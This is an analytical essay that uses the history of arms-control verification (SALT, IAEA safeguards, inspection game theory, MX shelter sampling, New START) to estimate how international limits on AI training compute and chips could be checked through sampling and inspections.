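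Kissinger raised the harder problem of whether the United States would really fire its submarine missiles if the Soviets destroyed the Minuteman force, knowing what damage would follow at home. A model can show that the submarines would survive, but not whether a president would use them. Packard added that the United States could not be as sure of the submarines as the panel's paper suggested, and others pointed out that an attack might cut communications with them.

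Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, complained that the report said too little about which proposals were sensitive to cheating and how much the cheating would matter, both strategically and diplomatically. Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff was stricter, saying that a proposal sensitive to cheating was unacceptable even if it was strategically acceptable.

A proposed ban on multiple warheads was sensitive in this way. Suppose the Soviets have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and use them against 1,000 American silos with the same reliability and a kill probability of 0.7. About 440 silos survive. If the Soviets have secretly put three warheads on 300 of the missiles, they have 600 more warheads, and only 292 silos survive. This violation adds no new silos for a satellite to photograph. Building 300 secret silos with single-warhead missiles would leave 366 survivors,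 and the silos would be far easier to find. An analyst who compares these results can tell the negotiators which kind of cheating most needs watching.

The panel then had difficulty finding something observable that would reveal this kind of cheating. One idea was to ban the flight tests that a multiple-warhead missile needs. But according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969), the panel's experts could not define a ban on releasing several objects in space that would stop such tests and still let American intelligence satellites operate. Richardson was unhappy about this and planned to try writing a definition himself.

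Another idea was to look for changes to the silos. *SALT Verification Panel Meeting September 19 1973* (Weiss, 1973) reports that the CIA expected two of the new Soviet missiles to need modified silos and the largest, the SS-18, to need a new one. If so, analysts could use satellites to count the silos that might hold multiple-warhead missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not wholly agree, and Schlesinger was preparing a memorandum on his own doubts. The panel could therefore calculate the effect of a violation more easily than it could judge whether the violation would be detected.

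### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, in time for the United States to respond effectively. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, defended SALT II on this basis, telling senators that the Soviets were in a "double bind" because they could hide only violations too small to matter.

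The table of hidden warheads gives Brown some support. It takes hundreds of extra missiles to change the result much, and a country would struggle to build, test and man that many in secret. But his argument depends on both sides already having very large forces, a point that the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* could have pressed harder. That 1978 paper criticized a State Department report for conceding that some cheating could go undetected. Heritage thought the risk unwarranted and predicted that Congress would be reluctant to approve a treaty that the Soviets could evade even in part.

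*The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers the wider dispute. Some critics of "adequate" verification cared about every violation, including those with no military effect, because a breach shows how far one can trust the other party. They also feared that a government that let small breaches pass would not be believed when it objected to large ones. This worry is reasonable, but acting on it puts a heavy load on the monitoring system, because sensors set to catch minor breaches also produce more false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one.

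Other critics were suspicious on principle. They liked to say that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden, which is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. These critics wanted the Soviets to prove that they were not cheating, which SIPRI considers impossible in principle. When one senator asked Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he had been "adequately faithful", Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative offered. He meant that without a standard of adequacy there would be no treaty.

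President Reagan's administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first ACDA director, said negotiators would start from limits that mattered strategically, even if satellites alone couldn't check them, and then work out what else was needed to verify them. He also said verification should leave fewer ambiguous situations, because unresolved compliance questions sour later negotiations.

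SIPRI thinks the new word was mostly a way for Reagan's team to distance itself from its predecessors. This seems right about the word but a little unfair to Rostow, whose first principle could lead to better treaties if the other side accepted the extra inspection. But if negotiators tried to remove all ambiguity by agreeing only to limits they could verify without any doubt, they would have to give up on a chemical weapons ban and a complete ban on nuclear tests.

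The two camps mostly disagreed about what nuclear weapons are for. If a country needs only enough weapons to retaliate, it can tolerate large shifts in the balance, but if even a modest lead gives one side political leverage, small violations matter a lot. An exchange model can't settle this disagreement because it includes missile numbers but not political influence.

A proposal to stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons shows how much the military and political significance of a violation can differ. Its supporters would have called it adequately verifiable if inspectors could detect secret production of more than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. About 1 per cent a year, or 1 tonne of plutonium, could then go undetected, which is small compared with the existing stockpile. But SIPRI calculated that 1 per cent of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons,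 and Brown expected a president who called this level of verification adequate to end up on the front page of the New York Times.

Once officials have agreed on the size of violation that matters, they have to choose a probability of detecting it. Seismologists can estimate the chance that a network will detect an underground test of a given size. According to SIPRI, a worried government may want that chance to be 90 per cent, while 30 per cent may be enough to deter a potential cheat. If a state needs five secret tests, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of detection, the chance that at least one is detected is 83 per cent, close to what the worried government wants.

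### The IAEA's 8 kilograms

The IAEA could not leave these judgements to each government, because its inspectors needed one plan for dozens of countries. Its standard agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed it to "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, but did not define "timely" or "significant". The agency's advisers supplied numbers for both later in the 1970s.

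A significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and the 8 kg figure allows for what a first-time bomb maker would lose in processing.

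The time limits are based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal might take about a week, fresh plutonium oxide a few weeks, plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium up to a year. The IAEA therefore aimed to detect a diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Planners commonly wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and inspectors used such targets to calculate how many items to sample.

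Critics have attacked each of these figures. Analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kg of plutonium, and that the IAEA should cut its figure from 8 kg to 1 kg. The one-month goal is longer than the time needed to shape plutonium metal for a bomb, so the alarm could come after the bomb was made. A state could also take 4 kg from each of two plants and stay below the figure at both. In a large plant, the error in measuring the plutonium can exceed 8 kg.

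The critics seem right that 8 kg is too high for a skilled state. But it gave every inspector and government the same target, which "adequate" never did. The figure is also sensible for states without bombs, which the treaty was mostly about. A tonne of plutonium was 1 per cent of the American stockpile but is also 125 significant quantities, so whether it is trivial or alarming depends on what its owner already has.

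### How large a hidden training run matters

A verifier of an AI agreement would need the same three things: an amount, a time and a probability. The amount is the easiest place to start. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip (about the speed of an H100) and 40 per cent utilisation.

A run of this size is no longer unusually large. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and the compute used for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. After one more year of that growth, a 90-day run would need about 160,000 chips of this speed. Chips twice as fast would halve that number, so it makes sense to count in H100-equivalents.

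There is much less consensus on what threshold an agreement should set. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. On the assumptions used here, runs of these sizes would take 320, 3,200 and 320,000 chips for 90 days, a thousandfold range in what would count as significant. For comparison, the IAEA's critics wanted to change its plutonium figure by a factor of eight.

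*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations, and would also require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach that limit, so it looks harmless by itself. Twenty such clusters could reach it in 90 days if they could share the work efficiently.

All these numbers shrink as algorithms improve. The next table starts from the 32,000 chips and shows how many would be needed in later years to reach the same ability in 90 days, at three rates of improvement.

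| Years after signing | Compute needed falls 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 | 540 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 | less than 1 |

The columns cover most of what researchers have estimated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. The middle column is the central estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

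Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They assumed that the score equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models that differed only in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

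Like kill probability in the missile calculation, k is an uncertain number that the answer depends on heavily. The three Llama families gave values of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20, which lead to yearly compute savings of about 20, 5 and 4 times. Allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues can only place the saving between 1 and 50 times a year. A compute limit would hold indefinitely at the bottom of that range and be nearly worthless within two years at the top.

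*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect a slower decline under an agreement. It attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes: the move from an older type of network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. If that is generally true, a cheat with a small cluster gains less than the table suggests, and a cap on large runs might itself slow the discovery of better methods. The evidence comes from extrapolation and stops in 2023, so it would be risky to base a treaty on it.

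#### Whether the double bind holds for AI

Brown's argument holds only if the violations that matter are larger than those a state can hide. For AI, the size of violation that a state can hide is fairly well studied. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that outsiders can find most data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

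If the significant run is 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the double bind holds at first, because the run needs 32,000 chips and satellites can find a site with 10,000. As algorithms improve, the number of chips needed falls to 10,000 after about 13 months if the compute needed drops threefold a year, after about 8 months if it drops sixfold, and after three to four months if it drops sixtyfold. Even without better algorithms, a cheat could finish the full 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months at a site with just under 10,000 chips.

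Deliberate concealment makes this worse. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. The survey's guess is that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100, they would be enough for about thirty simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. Nobody thinks that one owner has them all, but a verifier would have to find most of them to prove that no such run is possible.

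The time limit for detection would probably have to be stricter than the IAEA's. Missing plutonium stays in one or a few places, and inspectors can keep looking for it. Model weights are a file, and Barnett notes that those of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. He argues that a state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that every copy was gone. He also points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. Finding a hidden training run after it ends is therefore much less useful than finding it while it is going on.

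Suppose the verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a 90-day run before it finishes, and gets one independent look each month. Each look needs a 54 per cent chance of success, since three failures in a row would then happen about 10 per cent of the time. A cheat with three times as many chips could finish in 30 days, leaving one look, which would need a 90 per cent chance of success. Chemistry and engineering set the time available in the nuclear case, but here the cheat can shorten it by using more chips, although more chips are also easier to notice.

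#### What the extra capability is worth

These calculations all assume that some figure, such as 10²⁶ operations, is the amount that matters. Scher and Thiergart considered whether a verifier should care about 1,000 chips, 10,000 or 100,000 and concluded that current information did not allow a firm answer. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about technical rules in general. Even if a state proved beyond doubt that its model used fewer than a certain number of operations, someone would still have to show that this number is related to the danger.

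One could try to build the equivalent of an exchange model from the work of Ho and colleagues. With their average k of 0.168, a hidden run with ten times the permitted compute raises a model's score by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39. The leading models' scores have been rising by about 0.55 a year, so the violator gains the equivalent of roughly eight months of progress. The lowest and highest values of k give six and ten months. Negotiators might use such estimates to decide, for example, that a three-month lead is tolerable and a year's lead is not.

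There are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. k is based on Llama models from 2023 and 2024, before developers relied heavily on extra inference. Ho and colleagues also warn that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their scores predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. Two models with the same score could therefore differ a lot in how much they would help someone attack a power grid, and the tests that make up the score weren't designed to measure that.

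The larger gap is that nobody knows how much an eight-month lead would matter. A missile calculation gives a number of surviving silos, and a general can say something about what they could do. For AI, there is no agreed account of how a lead turns into harm or military advantage. An eight-month lead might mean slightly better software, or it might mean a system that speeds up AI research and so widens the lead.

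Barnett deals with this cautiously, counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, help substantially in building another model that could, or become either after modification. He also expects that it may be impossible to know when governments are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, so he wants them to act early. This resembles the IAEA's reasoning, which starts from what one can no longer rule out. But the IAEA's figure rested on a bomb that had exploded, and bomb designers could argue about how far below 6 kg a competent team might go. Barnett's definition rests on no comparable event, and with a long enough chain of assistance and modification it could cover ordinary models.

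Analysts have no AI equivalent of kill probability, which would be a measured link between training compute and a specific harmful ability. Developers could look for such a link by training models of different sizes with the same methods and testing each on that ability. They would have to repeat the work as methods improved, and they would be building some of the models that an agreement might forbid.

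## Sharing out a limited number of inspections

Even when governments agree on the size of violation they want to catch, their inspectors can't check everything, because visits cost money, interrupt work and reveal things that the hosts would like to keep secret. Before ACDA existed, analysts were already working on how many checks are enough and where to make them. Melman (1958) argued in *Inspection for Disarmament* that inspection only had to make evasion extremely difficult, because no system could guarantee perfect compliance. His book included a chapter by Herbert Solomon on sampling.

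### Checking a random sample

The simplest plan is to pick items at random from a list. If the list has N items, r of them break the agreement, and inspectors check n, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no violation. For example, take a list of 10 items with 2 violations among them, and 3 checks. There are 120 ways to choose 3 items from 10, and 56 of them miss both violations, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

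When r is small compared with N, the probability of detection is approximately 1 − (1 − n/N)^r. Each violating item is left out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and the cheating goes undetected only if all r items are left out.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips, and inspectors worry that it has altered some of them, perhaps to switch off the logs of what they compute. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check.

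| Altered chips among 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 36 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 360 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 30,000 |

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the proportion of altered chips. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, it is roughly three divided by that proportion, so finding one of 1,000 altered chips among a million takes about as many checks as finding one of 100 among 100,000. Large violations therefore take few checks to detect. If a country with a million declared chips had moved away the 32,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations, fewer than 100 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of turning up a missing chip. The number of checks becomes unmanageable only if inspectors must be able to detect as few as ten missing chips.

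These figures are optimistic, though, because they assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they check. If they recognise half, they need about 5,900 checks instead of 2,950. If they recognise one in five and there are only ten altered chips, even checking all 100,000 gives them an 89 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the test wrongly flags one good chip in a thousand. Inspectors who check 2,950 chips in an honest country would get at least one false alarm about 95 per cent of the time. They would need a slower, more accurate test for any chips that failed the quick one.

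Inspectors would also be tempted to save effort by opening a few racks and checking every chip inside. Suppose the 100,000 chips sit in 1,000 racks of 100, and inspectors check all the chips in 30 random racks. If the cheat has put one altered chip in each of 100 racks, the inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the cheat has put all 100 altered chips in the same rack, the chance is 3 per cent, although the inspectors check 3,000 chips in both cases.

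### An opponent who can count

A cheat who fills one rack with altered chips is responding to the inspection plan, and the formula doesn't account for that. Melvin Dresher of RAND addressed this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), warning that the other side might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. His examples were weapons from an assembly line, under a limit on production, and seismic events, under a ban on nuclear tests.

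In Dresher's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side can break the agreement in one period, and it can count the inspections as they happen. The violation succeeds unless the inspector visits during that period and catches it.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose a successful violation gives the violator 1 and the inspector −1, a caught violation gives the violator −1 and the inspector 1, and compliance gives both 0. The table shows the inspector's payoff for each combination of choices in the first period.

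| | Other side complies in period 1 | Other side violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect in period 1 | −1, because a safe violation follows in period 2 | +1 |
| Save the inspection | 0, because the threat of inspection deters a violation in period 2 | −1 |

A fixed plan fails here because if the inspector always inspects first, the other side waits and cheats in the second period, and if the inspector always waits, the other side cheats at once. The inspector should therefore choose at random, inspecting first with probability p. The inspector's expected payoff is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, against an immediate violation and −p against a party that waits. The inspector does best by making these equal, so that the other side gains nothing by guessing the plan. Setting 2p − 1 = −p gives p = 1/3.

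The inspector then loses 1/3 on average whatever the other side does. The chance of inspecting early is less than a half because saving the inspection for the last period completely protects that period, whereas using it early leaves the other side free to cheat afterwards.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the solution for any number of periods and inspections. With the same payoffs, let S(n, m) be the sum C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). An inspector with m inspections left for n periods should inspect now with probability S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m), and the violator's expected gain is C(n − 1, m) / S(n, m). For one violation in a year of twelve monthly periods, this gives:

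| Inspections in the year | Chance of inspecting in the first month | Violator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 41% | 0.18 |
| 9 | 49% | 0.01 |

A single inspection achieves very little, and nine are nearly as good as twelve. The penalty also matters. In the two-period game, if a violator loses three times as much by being caught as they gain by succeeding, the inspector needs to inspect in the first period only one time in five, and the violator's expected gain drops from 1/3 to 1/5.

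The other side may plan several violations, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material where the last one completes a bomb. Von Stengel also found that the inspector's best schedule stays the same however many violations the other side plans and however many have already succeeded. This makes the model more practical, because an inspector who skipped a month can't know what happened in it. Von Stengel proved that this result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, which real treaties don't arrange.

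#### Announcing the plan

Michael Maschler, a mathematician who studied inspection for ACDA, dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain. A government that catches a violation would still have preferred compliance, because the violation means its treaty has failed. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966), he also let the inspector announce a randomised plan in advance. The other side can't do the same, because it would be openly threatening to break its promise to comply.

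Suppose, in the two-period game, that the inspector loses 1 from a successful violation and 1/2 from a caught one. If the inspector keeps the plan private, the other side violates in the first period two times in three, and the inspector's average loss is 2/3. Now suppose the inspector publicly commits to inspecting in the first period with probability 1/3, using a roulette wheel that both sides can watch. The other side then does equally well by complying or cheating in the first period, and even a tiny increase in the inspection rate would make complying strictly better, so it complies until the inspection is gone. The inspector's average loss falls to 1/3, and the chance of a violation at any point falls from 78 per cent to 33 per cent, although the inspector still has one inspection and the same odds of using it in the first period.

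The announcement works because it makes the threat of inspection credible. An inspector who expects compliance would rather save the visit, and the other side knows this, so without a commitment it can't be sure the visit will come. Committing to the wheel means carrying out inspections even when the inspector expects to find nothing, which a government might find hard to defend to its treasury.

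The plan still fails once the inspections run out, because the other side then cheats. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the frequency of inspections instead of their number, using a public randomising device. If every period has the same chance p of an inspection, and getting caught is b times as bad for the cheater as success is good, cheating stops being worthwhile once p reaches 1/(1 + b). With b at 9, a 10 per cent chance is enough. If the periods are months, that averages slightly more than one visit a year. The hosts would have to accept three or four visits in some years.

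The weak point is b, because nobody can measure what a secret missile is worth to a government or how much the government would mind getting caught. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extended the announced plan to inspections that can give false alarms, but analysts still have to supply the payoffs. The theory works better for ticket checks on public transport, where the fare and the fine are known. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) thought the theory could give concrete advice on ticket checks, but that in arms control it mainly gave insight into the nature of the problem.

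This seems a fair description of how people used it. Blackett, the wartime analyst, was harsher and wrote in 1961 that the influence of game theory was "almost wholly detrimental". O'Neill (1990) cites this remark in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, but considers it a myth that game theory shaped nuclear strategy at all. He could find almost no early strategist who had built and solved a game model. Inspection was one of the few subjects for which mathematicians did build and solve such models.

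### Seven inspections or three

According to O'Neill, the test-ban talks of the early 1960s prompted this research. The United States asked for seven inspections a year to settle cases where seismograph readings could have come from either an explosion or an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three, and the talks on a complete ban stalled.

The numbers reflected an old dispute over whether inspection could come before disarmament. The Soviets saw inspecting armaments as a way to spy, a view the Arms Control Association traces to the late 1940s. *Arms Inspection*, a pamphlet on the dispute, summed up the two sides' positions as "no more control than there is disarmament" and "no more disarmament than there is control".

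The sampling formula shows how much more effective seven inspections would have been than three. Suppose the Soviet Union carries out five secret tests in a year, and inspectors choose at random among all the suspicious events, including real earthquakes.

| Suspicious events in the year | Chance that 3 inspections catch a test | Chance that 7 inspections catch a test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 92% |
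| 50 | 28% | 55% |
| 100 | 14% | 31% |

The number of suspicious events mattered more than the quota. A better seismograph network that cut the events from 100 to 20 would raise the value of three inspections from 14 per cent to 60 per cent, well above the value of seven inspections with the poorer network. Negotiators stuck on the quota could have put some of their effort into improving the seismographs.

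The inspector's problem is also close to Dresher's. If a suspicious event occurs in March, the inspectors must decide whether to use a visit on it and have fewer left for the rest of the year. O'Neill points out that getting more deterrence from each visit ought to help both the government that worries about compliance and the one that worries about spies. But the talks seem to have influenced the mathematics, and not the other way around. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which removed the need for a quota.

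*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how the field changed. Until about 1968, researchers concentrated on the test ban and paid little attention to measurement error. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty they turned to auditing nuclear material, which required statistics, and from 1985 they had to deal with the more intrusive inspections of treaties such as INF.

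### Missiles in 4,000 shelters

In the late 1970s the United States planned to protect a new missile, the MX, by moving a few missiles among a much larger number of shelters. An attacker would have to destroy every shelter to be sure of hitting the missiles. But the Soviet Union would want proof that the United States had not put extra missiles in the shelters that were supposed to be empty, and the Americans could not open the shelters to inspectors because the plan depended on keeping the missiles' locations secret.

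*A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (Berinati and Henry, 1980), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, compared three solutions. It assumed 4,000 shelters, 200 permitted missiles and between 20 and 200 illegal ones.

The contractor TRW proposed a kind of lottery. Each shelter has a numbered ball, and a neutral party puts a differently numbered cover over each ball. Only the missiles' owner learns which cover goes with which shelter. The owner removes and destroys the 200 covered balls for the shelters with permitted missiles, and declares that the other 3,800 shelters are empty. The inspectors then draw some of the remaining balls, uncover them and visit the matching shelters. An owner with 220 missiles can remove only 200 balls, so 20 balls for occupied shelters stay in the draw.

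In the scheme of W.J. Schultis, the neutral party divides the balls at random into 200 sets of 20. The owner says how many missiles are in each set, and the inspectors choose a few sets and open every shelter in them. In H.F. Cooper's scheme, the shelters are in 200 fixed groups of 20, with one missile in each group, so no balls are needed. Inspectors open one shelter in each of a number of groups. If they find a missile, they may search more shelters in that group for a second one. Berinati and Henry found that opening 11 more shelters worked best.

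The formula applies directly to the TRW lottery, with N at 3,800:

| Shelters opened | Chance of catching 20 extra missiles | Chance of catching 200 extra missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 66% |
| 100 | 41% | over 99% |

Berinati and Henry considered 200 extra missiles enough to make a country ready to start a war. All three schemes would almost certainly catch them with 100 openings. None of the schemes was very good at catching 20, and the TRW lottery would need more than 500 openings for a 95 per cent chance of doing so. Berinati and Henry thought that whether 20 extra missiles were acceptable might depend on how often inspections took place. If the extra missiles stayed in place, four independent inspections, each with a 41 per cent chance of detection, would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one.

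They also worked out how a cheating owner should lie. In Schultis's scheme, an honest owner would expect about 71 of the 200 sets to contain no missiles. An owner with 120 illegal missiles would have about 37 empty sets. If this owner claims 71, about 34 of the supposedly empty sets contain a missile, so opening one exposes the lie 48 per cent of the time. The best lie is to claim 52 empty sets, 96 with one missile and 52 with two. Opening a set declared to have no missiles or one missile then exposes the lie only about 30 per cent of the time.

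But this lie can be detected, because an honest random division would hardly ever produce so few empty sets. Even 63 empty sets, the best claim for an owner with only 40 illegal missiles, would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Inspectors can therefore check the declaration statistically before they inspect anything, and only a small violation can pass this check.

With 100 openings, the schemes differed in what they gave away:

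| Scheme | Occupied shelters revealed | What the owner must keep |
|---|---|---|
| TRW | None | A list of every missile's location |
| Schultis | About 5 | A system that can count the missiles in any set |
| Cooper | About 3 | Nothing |

Some officials worried that even a few revealed locations would help the Soviet Union test a secret method of detecting missiles. Schultis suggested that the owner could drive the declared missiles out of a set before the inspectors arrived. A master list was also a risk, since a thief or spy who obtained it would know where everything was. Berinati and Henry concluded that no scheme was best on every measure, although TRW's was clearly the best at catching small violations.

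They did not examine ways of rigging the draw, so their results depend on the neutral party being honest and competent. The scheme was never tested in practice, because the Reagan administration cancelled the shelters in 1981.

An AI agreement could face the same difficulty, because a government may be willing to prove how many chips it has but unwilling to reveal where they all are. Sealed digital fingerprints could replace the covered balls. A country could commit to a list of locations without showing it, then reveal only the entries that the draw selects. The master list would remain the weak point, probably more so than in 1980, because hackers could now steal it from abroad.

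### Eighteen inspections a year

New START allowed 18 inspections a year, more than either side had wanted in the test-ban talks. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one deployed missile and count its warheads.

Suppose one side had 500 missiles and had secretly put extra warheads on 25 of them. If the other side used all ten of its annual visits to check one missile each, it would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 25 in a year, and a 79 per cent chance over three years. These are respectable odds for ten visits a year, and 25 missiles would be a small violation between forces of that size.

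Inspectors learned more from a New START visit than they would have from a test-ban visit. The sides exchanged data on their forces and gave every missile and bomber its own identifying number, so inspectors went to known bases and checked what they found against a list. One wrong item put the whole list in doubt. Under the proposed test ban, inspectors would have gone to the sites of tremors, which could have been next to a secret factory. I suspect this risk made the quota harder to agree on than the number of inspections did.

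A quota is also useless if inspections stop. The two sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, although the treaty stayed in force for almost six more years.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the strength of such arrangements by scoring 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Each score combines six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether the inspectors are independent, whether inspections are automatic, the provisions on national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. Access and the number of mechanisms get the highest weights. The work came out of a two-day event in April 2026.

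| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions. Biological weapons are among the most dangerous, yet they have one of the weakest verification systems. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these differences better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union were equals, so each could insist on strict checks of the other. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by certain events, but to resist deep access to systems and training data.

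That prediction is plausible, but the score is a poor guide to whether a regime would catch anyone. None of the six features is the number of inspections, so New START would apparently score the same with three visits a year as with 18, and its score would not change when the visits stopped. The researchers chose the weights themselves and acknowledge this by letting users adjust them. Anyone judging an AI agreement would do better to ask for the size of the declared population, the number of checks and the smallest violation that matters, and then use the formula.

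### Random checks on chips and workloads

Some AI proposals already rely on sampling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers how the United States could check that exported chips stay with the buyers it approved. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, has a small budget and old technology, so the paper suggests visits in which inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. It also suggests live video tours in which an auditor tells the staff which racks to open.

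Their most original idea is the random return request. The bureau would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip smuggled to another country would be hard to return in time. If smugglers had taken 5 per cent of a country's 50,000 imported chips, about 60 requests would give a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. Owners would hardly notice so few requests. One study of 1,056 such chips found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacement each year, which would mean about 225 replacements a year among 50,000 chips.

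The plan needs a register of who owns which chip. The bureau's records show what exporters have shipped, not what is at a site today. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry, starting in a few places where smuggling is most likely, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Fakes are a harder problem, because no sample is large enough if inspectors can't tell a dummy from a real server. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines that had already gone, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs. A stronger test would require a powered-on chip to prove its identity with a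 secret key inside it.

The same key makes it possible to check every chip in use instead of a sample. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which shows roughly the farthest away the chip can be. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100. A smuggler could still mislead the system by rerouting traffic or taking over a server, and it can't check chips in a warehouse or on a ship. Random requests would be most useful for those chips, and as an occasional test of the automatic system.

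Sampling can also show whether a chip does what its maker claims. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors compare a small random sample of finished chips with the agreed design. If the maker has hidden a flaw in the design itself, every chip has it, and inspectors need to sample only one. The flaw is still hard to recognise, because it may be a handful of altered circuits among billions. If the maker alters only selected chips, the table for 100,000 chips applies again.

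For computing work, Baker and colleagues consider having inspectors rerun parts of what a developer says it did. Suppose a developer splits its log of a training run into 10,000 segments, and 100 of them are false and conceal other work. Rerunning about 295 random segments, or 3 per cent of the computing, gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. If only ten segments are false, inspectors would have to rerun about a quarter of the work for the same chance, but a forbidden project that fits into 0.1 per cent of a run is probably too small to matter. Here too, a clever cheat would try to stop inspectors from recognizing a false segment when they check it. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to test for code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial rerun.

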